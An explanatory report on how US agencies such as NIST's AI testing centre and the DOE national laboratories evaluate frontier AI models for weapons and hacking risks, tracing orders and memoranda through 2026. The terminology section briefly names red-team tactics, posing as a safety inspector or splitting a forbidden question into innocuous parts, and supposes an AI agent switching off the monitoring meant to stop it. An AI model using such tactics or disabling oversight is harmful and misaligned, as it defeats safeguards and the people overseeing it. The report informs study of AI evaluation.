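# How Government Science Agencies and National Laboratories Evaluate Frontier AI Risk

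## What national science agencies and laboratories are, and why they test AI

Government science agencies are public bodies whose main work is research or measurement. Some do the research themselves, some pay universities to do it, and a few maintain measurement standards. Since 2023, several have also begun testing the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with weapons or with breaking into computer networks. They also run programmes to speed up AI development, so one agency can advance the technology and test it for hazards in the same year, sometimes on the same machines.

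Two organisations do most of the testing in the United States. The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, some of which began as part of the wartime atomic bomb project. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, was founded in 1901 to maintain the country's weights and measures. These origins still explain much of how the testing is divided between them.

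### Laboratories, measurement institutes and regulators

A national laboratory is one that a government funds and oversees, typically for research too large or too secret for a university. In the US, the government usually owns the site and a contractor hires the scientists. Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. For example, a Honeywell subsidiary took over management of Sandia National Laboratories in 2017.

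A national measurement institute keeps a country's units and reference standards. A factory checks its scales against a calibrated weight, the calibration firm checks that weight against a more accurate one, and the chain of checks ends at the institute. NIST fills this role in the US, as the National Physical Laboratory does in Britain. NIST also sells reference samples of known composition, so that chemists in different laboratories can check whether their instruments agree. When measurement scientists evaluate AI, they likewise ask what a score measures and how far off it might be before they ask what score a model got.

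Unlike a science agency or national laboratory, a regulator has legal power over what others do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor, while Argonne National Laboratory, which has designed reactors since the 1940s, can only report what it finds. Until 1975, the US combined these roles in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. Critics thought the agency was putting promotion ahead of regulation, and Congress split it, moving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to the body that became the Department of Energy.

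NIST relies on voluntary cooperation in its AI work. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's description of its AI testing unit, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

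### The American bodies

Most of DOE's laboratories do open science. Three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and for stopping their spread. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. After the US halted nuclear test explosions in 1992, these laboratories had to judge the condition of ageing warheads largely by simulation, and they bought enormous computers to do it.

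DOE has three of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Livermore's El Capitan, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing for a January hearing. The other two, Oak Ridge's Frontier and Argonne's Aurora, belong to open-science laboratories.

The Department of Energy's role in AI testing follows from its nuclear weapons work. Through the National Nuclear Security Administration, it leads the government's evaluations of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI* page, and it coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across agencies.

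NIST's first large AI assignment came from a law that took effect in January 2021, which required it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Testing came later and is done by a small unit that NIST describes as industry's main point of contact in the government. The unit leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It also compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors (hidden means of access) in foreign systems. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST describes as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. Later that year it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

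In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called CAISI "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

On paper, the mandates of NIST and DOE overlap. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put NIST's unit in the lead on national security risks from the most advanced models. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's summary of that assignment includes radiological and nuclear weapons, where DOE also claims the lead. Secrecy rules probably settle most of the conflict in practice, since an unclassified test cannot contain weapon-design secrets. Two other science bodies are less involved in the testing. The National Science Foundation funds AI research and education,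 and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates the agencies.

### One centre, three names

The Biden administration set up NIST's AI testing unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he referred to what he called censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

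The third name came from a presidential order at the end of September 2026, in which President Trump told every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The unit's tasks have barely changed. NIST's current list matches Lutnick's 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. When NIST writes about "SI systems", it therefore means ordinary AI systems and is not claiming that they surpass human minds. From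 here on, "the NIST centre" means this unit under any of its three names.

### What the testers mean by their words

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it is now far less capable than the leading models.

Frontier risk is the chance that such a model causes large-scale harm. People may misuse the model, as when a criminal gang has it write the software for an attack on hospitals. The model's own behaviour may also cause harm. For example, an AI agent with broad access to a company's servers might switch off the monitoring that would have stopped it. The NIST centre's published remit puts more emphasis on misuse. It refers to "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

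A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. This difference matters because an attacker with some expertise can ask fifty times and keep the best answer. In chemistry, an evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about toxic compounds and count the correct answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the NIST centre. It is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

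Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A model may have all the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent but refuse to share it. In red teaming, people or programs try to draw out the harmful behaviour despite these safeguards, perhaps by posing as a safety inspector or splitting one forbidden question into twenty harmless-looking ones. A model with deep knowledge and strong safeguards would score high on the chemistry benchmark but give a red team little dangerous help. News that a model "passed government testing" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which test the government ran.

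Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with a model, compared with other available tools. Suppose 200 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Half have the model, and half have a search engine and textbooks. If 30 of the 100 with the model succeed and 20 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is ten percentage points:

uplift = 30/100 − 20/100 = 0.10

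With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about twelve points either way, so the trial could not rule out that the model made no difference or that it produced an uplift of twenty points.

Researchers call such trials human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run them and found methodological problems throughout the study process. Official guidance is still in draft. The NIST centre is taking comments on its document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027.

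A testbed is a controlled computing environment in which testers set models against realistic systems. To learn whether a model could break into a water utility, they can build a copy of the utility's control network, cut it off from the internet and let the model attack it. The Department of Energy (DOE) uses the word more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, written before the NIST centre was renamed in 2025, lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Much of that equipment is for trying out new chips, though DOE teams also use testbeds for red teaming.

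### The case for giving them the work

Secrecy is the best argument for using the weapons laboratories. If a model produces a confident page on how to shape the explosive charges in a nuclear weapon, the people who can judge whether it is right hold security clearances, and they would check it against classified facts. An AI company therefore cannot write the answer key on its own. Even the list of questions could be sensitive, because it would show which details matter. Cleared staff at a weapons laboratory can write the questions, grade the answers and tell the company as much as the rules allow.

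This argument is weaker outside the nuclear field. A good deal of dangerous biology is published in journals, and many of the best hackers work for private firms. A government tester may still know things in these fields that others don't, such as what a hostile state is trying to build, but it has no comparable monopoly on expertise.

DOE also has computers for every category of information it handles, from open science to classified data, and the larger ones can run heavy AI workloads. The main advantage is probably having machines that can lawfully hold weapons data and that someone other than the AI developer controls. Such machines are rarer than very large clusters, which the leading AI companies own themselves.

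NIST bases its claim to a role in AI testing on measurement. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the NIST centre's blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. For example, a benchmark of mathematics problems measures accuracy on those problems, but people report the score as "mathematical reasoning". Other reports leave out error bars or give no human result for comparison. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a high score may show only that the model had seen them before.

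NIST's new evaluation platform partly remedies that last fault by grading models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. NIST does not yet have remedies for most of the others. The post by Keller and colleagues is largely a list of open problems, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces another draft guide, the centre concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's knowledge of how to build a trustworthy measurement is valuable, but the agency has no reference standard for how dangerous an AI model is.

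National laboratories also have no commercial models to sell, so DOE offers its testbeds as "a neutral platform". By contrast, a company that evaluates its own model has a product launch that depends on the result, and a rival would benefit from a poor one.

One concern is that these bodies also promote the technology they test. In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation (NIST, 2026). Another is that they depend on the companies whose systems they test. Under voluntary agreements, those companies decide how much access to give, and they are also research partners of DOE's laboratories.

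## How executive orders assign and withdraw the work

American agencies test frontier models mainly because presidents instruct them to. Joe Biden issued the first broad instructions in an executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Trump has since issued his own instructions, which give some of the same tasks to different agencies.

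### The legal limits of an order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. Ballotpedia's page on a 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, explains that each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cites the authority on which the president relies. A president can use an order to choose among actions that agencies already have the legal power to take. For example, the energy secretary oversees laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so the president can tell the secretary to have them test, by a set date, what information an AI model can give about such weapons.

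An executive order cannot fund the work it assigns, because only Congress can appropriate money. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. An agency without new money has to take staff from other work or do the new job less thoroughly.

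An executive order also cannot give the president new power over companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman, who had ordered the commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wants to compel a company therefore needs a statute, though sometimes an old one is enough. Biden's 2023 order required AI developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

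The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature and need not give a reason. The agency then loses the instruction but keeps its staff, its equipment and any powers it has by statute. A final regulation is harder to undo because the agency usually has to invite public comment again before repealing it.

Presidents also issue national security memoranda. These have much the same legal force as executive orders, but presidents can keep all or part of them secret.

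### Order 14110: the first assignments

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave DOE 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed (Federal Register, 2023). At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that might represent "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that tests would remain useful for newer models.

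Biden's order also required DOE to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A weapons programme could use a laboratory's method for getting weapons advice out of a model, and the restriction was meant to keep the laboratory's work separate from weapons development.

NIST also had 270 days to write guidelines that would help developers red-team their own models, and to start an initiative on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", focused on areas such as hacking and biology. Neither task required NIST to test a company's model itself. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to do the work, though the order did not create it.

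The compulsory part of the order applied to companies. By 28 January 2024, the commerce secretary had to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined these as large general-purpose models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. Until Commerce wrote more precise criteria, the reporting requirement depended on a threshold of training compute.

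Companies had to disclose their training plans, security measures, red-team results, and who held the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone copying the model would need them. Only this reporting requirement entitled the government to information even if a developer did not want to cooperate. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

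### The 2024 memorandum: who tests what

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of 24 October 2024, divided the testing by subject and by level of secrecy. It made the AI Safety Institute, now the NIST centre, the main point of contact for developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model might do on its own. The memorandum assigned testing for nuclear risk to DOE instead.

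Within 180 days, the institute was to try to run early tests on at least two frontier models before their release, subject to "private sector cooperation". It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made in August 2024, that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

DOE's assignment was more detailed. Within 120 days, the department was to seek to develop "rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks, working mainly through the NNSA. This was to include computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations that staff would keep up to date, and an interface for human experts to red-team a model. It was also to include legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model into a secure facility quickly, because the other components would be of little use without them.

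Within 180 days, DOE had to use this equipment to test a frontier model and finish an initial evaluation no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model. The testers were to examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) that might make it more capable. Testing only the supplied version could miss capabilities that someone who stole the weights might add through fine-tuning.

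DOE was to report to the president within 270 days and every year after that. It had to summarize its findings, recommend whether anything needed correcting, and judge whether its own methods were adequate. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. DOE also had 270 days to set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests.

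The earliest of these testing deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office, so Biden's most specific instructions had to be carried out by officials serving a president who had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI policy. DOE was to send its reports to the president, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the deadlines it met.

### Revocation and the Action Plan

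Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

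The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from companies. It had less effect on the tasks given to DOE and NIST, whose deadlines had passed six months earlier. It also left NSM-25 in force, because Order 14148 required the national security adviser only to review Biden's security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, put the testing back into presidential policy. It recommended that the NIST centre lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that had "relevant expertise" in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. That recommendation did not name DOE, though the description plainly fits the department. The plan justified the work partly on the grounds that American companies led the field,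 so dangers in their models would probably give an early view of what foreign adversaries would have later.

The Action Plan's recommendations had no deadlines, and some older terms were used differently. Order 14110 had defined a testbed as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The Action Plan recommended that DOE and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers could "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market", a recommendation that a laboratory could meet without looking for dangers.

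The range of topics for testing also narrowed. NSM-25 had called for tests to cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. Under the Action Plan, NIST was to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and the NIST centre was to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

### Order 14409: the security agencies take the lead

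In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on a new order. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, hours before it was due, over concerns that the draft could slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added an explicit statement that the order created no mandate, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security.

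Section 3 of Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. CISA helps to defend civilian government networks and services such as water and power. The three had 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

One task was to create a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it. The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model qualified. They could also give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Developers and officials would choose those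 partners together.

The order names NIST only among the offices that the three leaders must consult, and they can decide against its views. The list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult before designating a model includes the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but not NIST. The order does not name DOE, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate" with which the leaders coordinate.

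The order's choice of agencies follows from the risk it addresses. The threshold for a covered frontier model concerns only hacking, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. An order about hacking can reasonably leave out the nuclear laboratories. The omission becomes a problem only if people mistake the list of "covered" models for a general register of dangerous ones, as the name could lead them to do.

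Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to another article on Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invoked no statute that would support it, and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) adds that the same section creates what a licensing system would need most, a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress would already have that benchmark if it ever wanted to require approval for new models.

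Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary even now. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank leans left and often opposes Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

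The timing supports its argument but doesn't show why OpenAI agreed. In this episode, the government's leverage came from export controls, which Commerce imposes under statutes that Congress passed years ago. Order 14409 neither granted that power nor limited it, and the promise in section 3(c) covers only what section 3 authorises. A developer could ask a court whether export law extends this far, but it would have to sue a government that is also a large customer.

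### NSPM-11 and the end of the 2024 memorandum

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, three days after signing Order 14409. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced both the memorandum and its "associated guidance". In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates".

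The replacement, NSPM-11, is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly and making sure it works. It covers whether the systems the government itself uses are reliable and controllable, and whether a supplier could switch them off, whereas NSM-25 covered whether a company's model could help someone build a bomb. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing the government's systems. A roadmap for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include an "AI test range" if money was available.

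NSPM-11 directs DOE to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched with Executive Order 14363 in November 2025, and to help companies protect their most advanced technology from theft. That help may include joint red-team exercises. But the published text does not repeat the instruction to test frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, the 30-day limit for an evaluation, or the requirement for an annual report to the president. It is also not addressed to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency.

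Trump may have given the nuclear task to DOE again in secret. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, and testing AI for nuclear risks would be a natural subject for it. But according to the public documents, the clearest presidential instruction to the weapons laboratories on AI testing has lapsed, and nothing equivalent has replaced it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished later that month (CBS News, *White House framework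 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

That had not changed by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's critique and is not a neutral observer, but the absence of the document is easy to verify. No report of its release had appeared by early December.

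There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A published threshold would show developers how to stay just below it, and published test problems could end up in training data. These reasons do not obviously apply to the rules of participation. Until the White House publishes those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the three lead agencies have brought in DOE or given NIST more work than the order required.

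### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order and a separate accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

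*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

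A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, handles the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should deal with rapid AI development. At the same meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use applications", and the control of models, which is a wider range of dangers than Order 14409 covers.

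The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

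None of the December commitments gives a task to the NIST centre or a national laboratory. The companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Companies also do this in financial accounting, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, so the security agencies lead here as well.

### Whether the testing outlived the order

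The table sets out what became of the main tasks.

| Source | Task | Who | Deadline | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Evaluation tools and testbeds | DOE | 26 July 2024 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025; DOE still offers testbeds |
| Order 14110 | Testing and red-teaming guidelines | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Instruction revoked; NIST still writes testing guidance |
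| Order 14110 | Compulsory company reports | Commerce | 28 January 2024 | Ended with the order |
| NSM-25 | Classified nuclear testing | DOE, through the NNSA | 21 February 2025 | Rescinded in June 2026; no public replacement |
| NSM-25 | Voluntary tests of two models before release | NIST centre | 22 April 2025 | Rescinded; voluntary testing continues under the Action Plan |
| Action Plan | National security evaluations | NIST centre | None | Under way |
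| Order 14409 | Hacking benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August 2026 | Framework finished but unpublished |
| NSPM-11 | Standard tests for national security AI | NSA, director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Outcome not public |
| September accord | Hire external auditors | Six companies | 31 December 2026 | Pending and voluntary |

Government testing continued after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The NIST centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro fifteen months later, and DOE still describes itself as the leader of the government's nuclear evaluations. This may not mean that the work no longer needed the order that began it.

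The history only partly supports that conclusion. The NIST centre's testing of company models grew mainly out of the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, not Order 14110. Those agreements depended on the companies' consent, so revoking the order did not cancel them. The testers also still had a presidential instruction, NSM-25, which remained in force until June 2026, more than sixteen months into Trump's term. The centre's testing survived largely because Trump wanted it too. His Action Plan had called for much the same work almost a year before he rescinded NSM-25.

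The compulsory reports show more clearly what happens when the next president does not want to keep a policy. They existed only because Biden chose to use the Defense Production Act to require them, and they ended when he left office. Developers can still tell the government about a training run or a worrying red-team result, but Order 14110 no longer obliges them to.

DOE's testing of AI models for nuclear risk is the hardest case to judge. Its public basis is now the Action Plan's general reference to agencies with relevant expertise, together with the department's long-standing legal responsibility for nuclear weapons and nuclear secrets. That is probably enough to make the tests lawful, but it does not oblige anyone to run them. Unless the classified annex requires the tests or Congress has set aside money for them, an energy secretary who wanted the staff and computers for other work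 could stop the tests without the president revoking anything.

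## How the same laboratories speed up AI development

In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had told DOE to build tools for evaluating AI. In November, he signed Executive Order 14363, which put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. The order compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. DOE wants the programme to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade.

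Most Genesis projects apply AI to other fields, such as fusion power or the electricity grid. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), the programme's director, DOE under secretary Darío Gil, complained that people often miss this and talk only about the AI. But the order also promised "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The laboratories train new models, hold data that AI companies want, and employ thousands of scientists who can tell a company where its model goes wrong.

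### What the order requires

Executive Order 14363 requires the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that combines DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

Suppose a team wants a strong magnet without rare-earth metals. It could start with decades of alloy measurements from several laboratories. A scientific foundation model, a large model trained on data such as measurements and simulation results, would predict the properties of alloys that nobody has made. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, would pick candidates, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory. The robots would make and measure the alloys, and the results would be added to the data for the next round.

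The order gave the secretary a series of deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks, including those of industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to bring in outside data securely |
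| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments, and the standards they need |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president, and then every year |

There are no separate deadlines for the foundation models or the agents. The platform must supply them "to the maximum extent practicable", and the August demonstration depended on available funds. The president's science adviser leads the mission and coordinates the other agencies. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named NIST among those agencies from the start, so both main American testing bodies had a part in the programme.

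### What DOE had delivered by December 2026

DOE published 26 Genesis Mission challenges in February, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By November there were 33 challenges, and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge in less than a year.

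In June the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it designed with AI and supercomputers and partly 3D-printed. The agency, which runs the department's weapons work and also tests AI models for nuclear risk, called the vehicle the first tangible demonstration of the platform.

A broader demonstration followed on 22 July, a month before the deadline. It was a pre-recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), and it showed a Model Access Gateway that lets researchers choose among leading AI models without a separate purchase. Users also get simulation agents, laboratory datasets and a single sign-on that works with their existing institutional account. Oak Ridge's Gina Tourassi described the sign-on as an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, which is plausible because the 17 laboratories are run mostly by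 different contractors.

The data are further behind. A year into the Genesis Mission, Gil said that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Old experimental records can lack units, calibration details or notes on what went wrong, and a model trained on them will learn the errors as well as the physics.

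DOE's scientific foundation models are also at an early stage. In August the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies and universities to help produce open-weight models for science. DOE is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the AI company Arcee, according to Bennet (2026) in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*.

*Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reported on 3 December that, according to Gil, DOE was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. One DOE-funded project, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, aims to develop a shared system that runs particle accelerators autonomously.

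### The money and the partners

DOE opened a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It announced 278 awards in July. In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and a few small ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That made 297 projects at 369 institutions in the first year. FedScoop put the July awards at $250 million, so the two rounds total well over the original $293 million. DOE presumably found more money or counted later years.

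The larger total in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) needs more careful reading, because it counts commitments from more than 15 agencies, and agencies can put a Genesis label on research they already fund. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the programme, writes that DOE "recolored" $320 million this way in December 2025. That package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

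Company support grew quickly. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) reported $800 million in partner commitments through a consortium of its 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations. By November, the consortium had about 70 participating organisations and the commitments had reached $2.5 billion. This included $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, which Wilkinson (2026) reported in October in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Most of the commitments are computing credits and access to models, which the companies price themselves, so providing $1 billion in credits may cost them much less than $1 billion.

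Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November would cap funding for Genesis work in 2027 at about $468 million. The company commitments are more than five times that figure, though they may cover several years. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding".

### How company models came into the laboratories

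The national laboratories began working with AI companies' models well before the Genesis Mission. OpenAI began working with Los Alamos in July 2024 on the safe use of AI in biology, and three months later the laboratory published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers). In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its latest reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for staff at all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* describes this history.

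The jam session took place on 28 February 2025. DOE's laboratories planned for 1,000 scientists, and about 1,500 attended across nine sites. They put more than 4,000 research questions to the models in over 20,000 prompts. OpenAI's models included o3-mini, and Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week.

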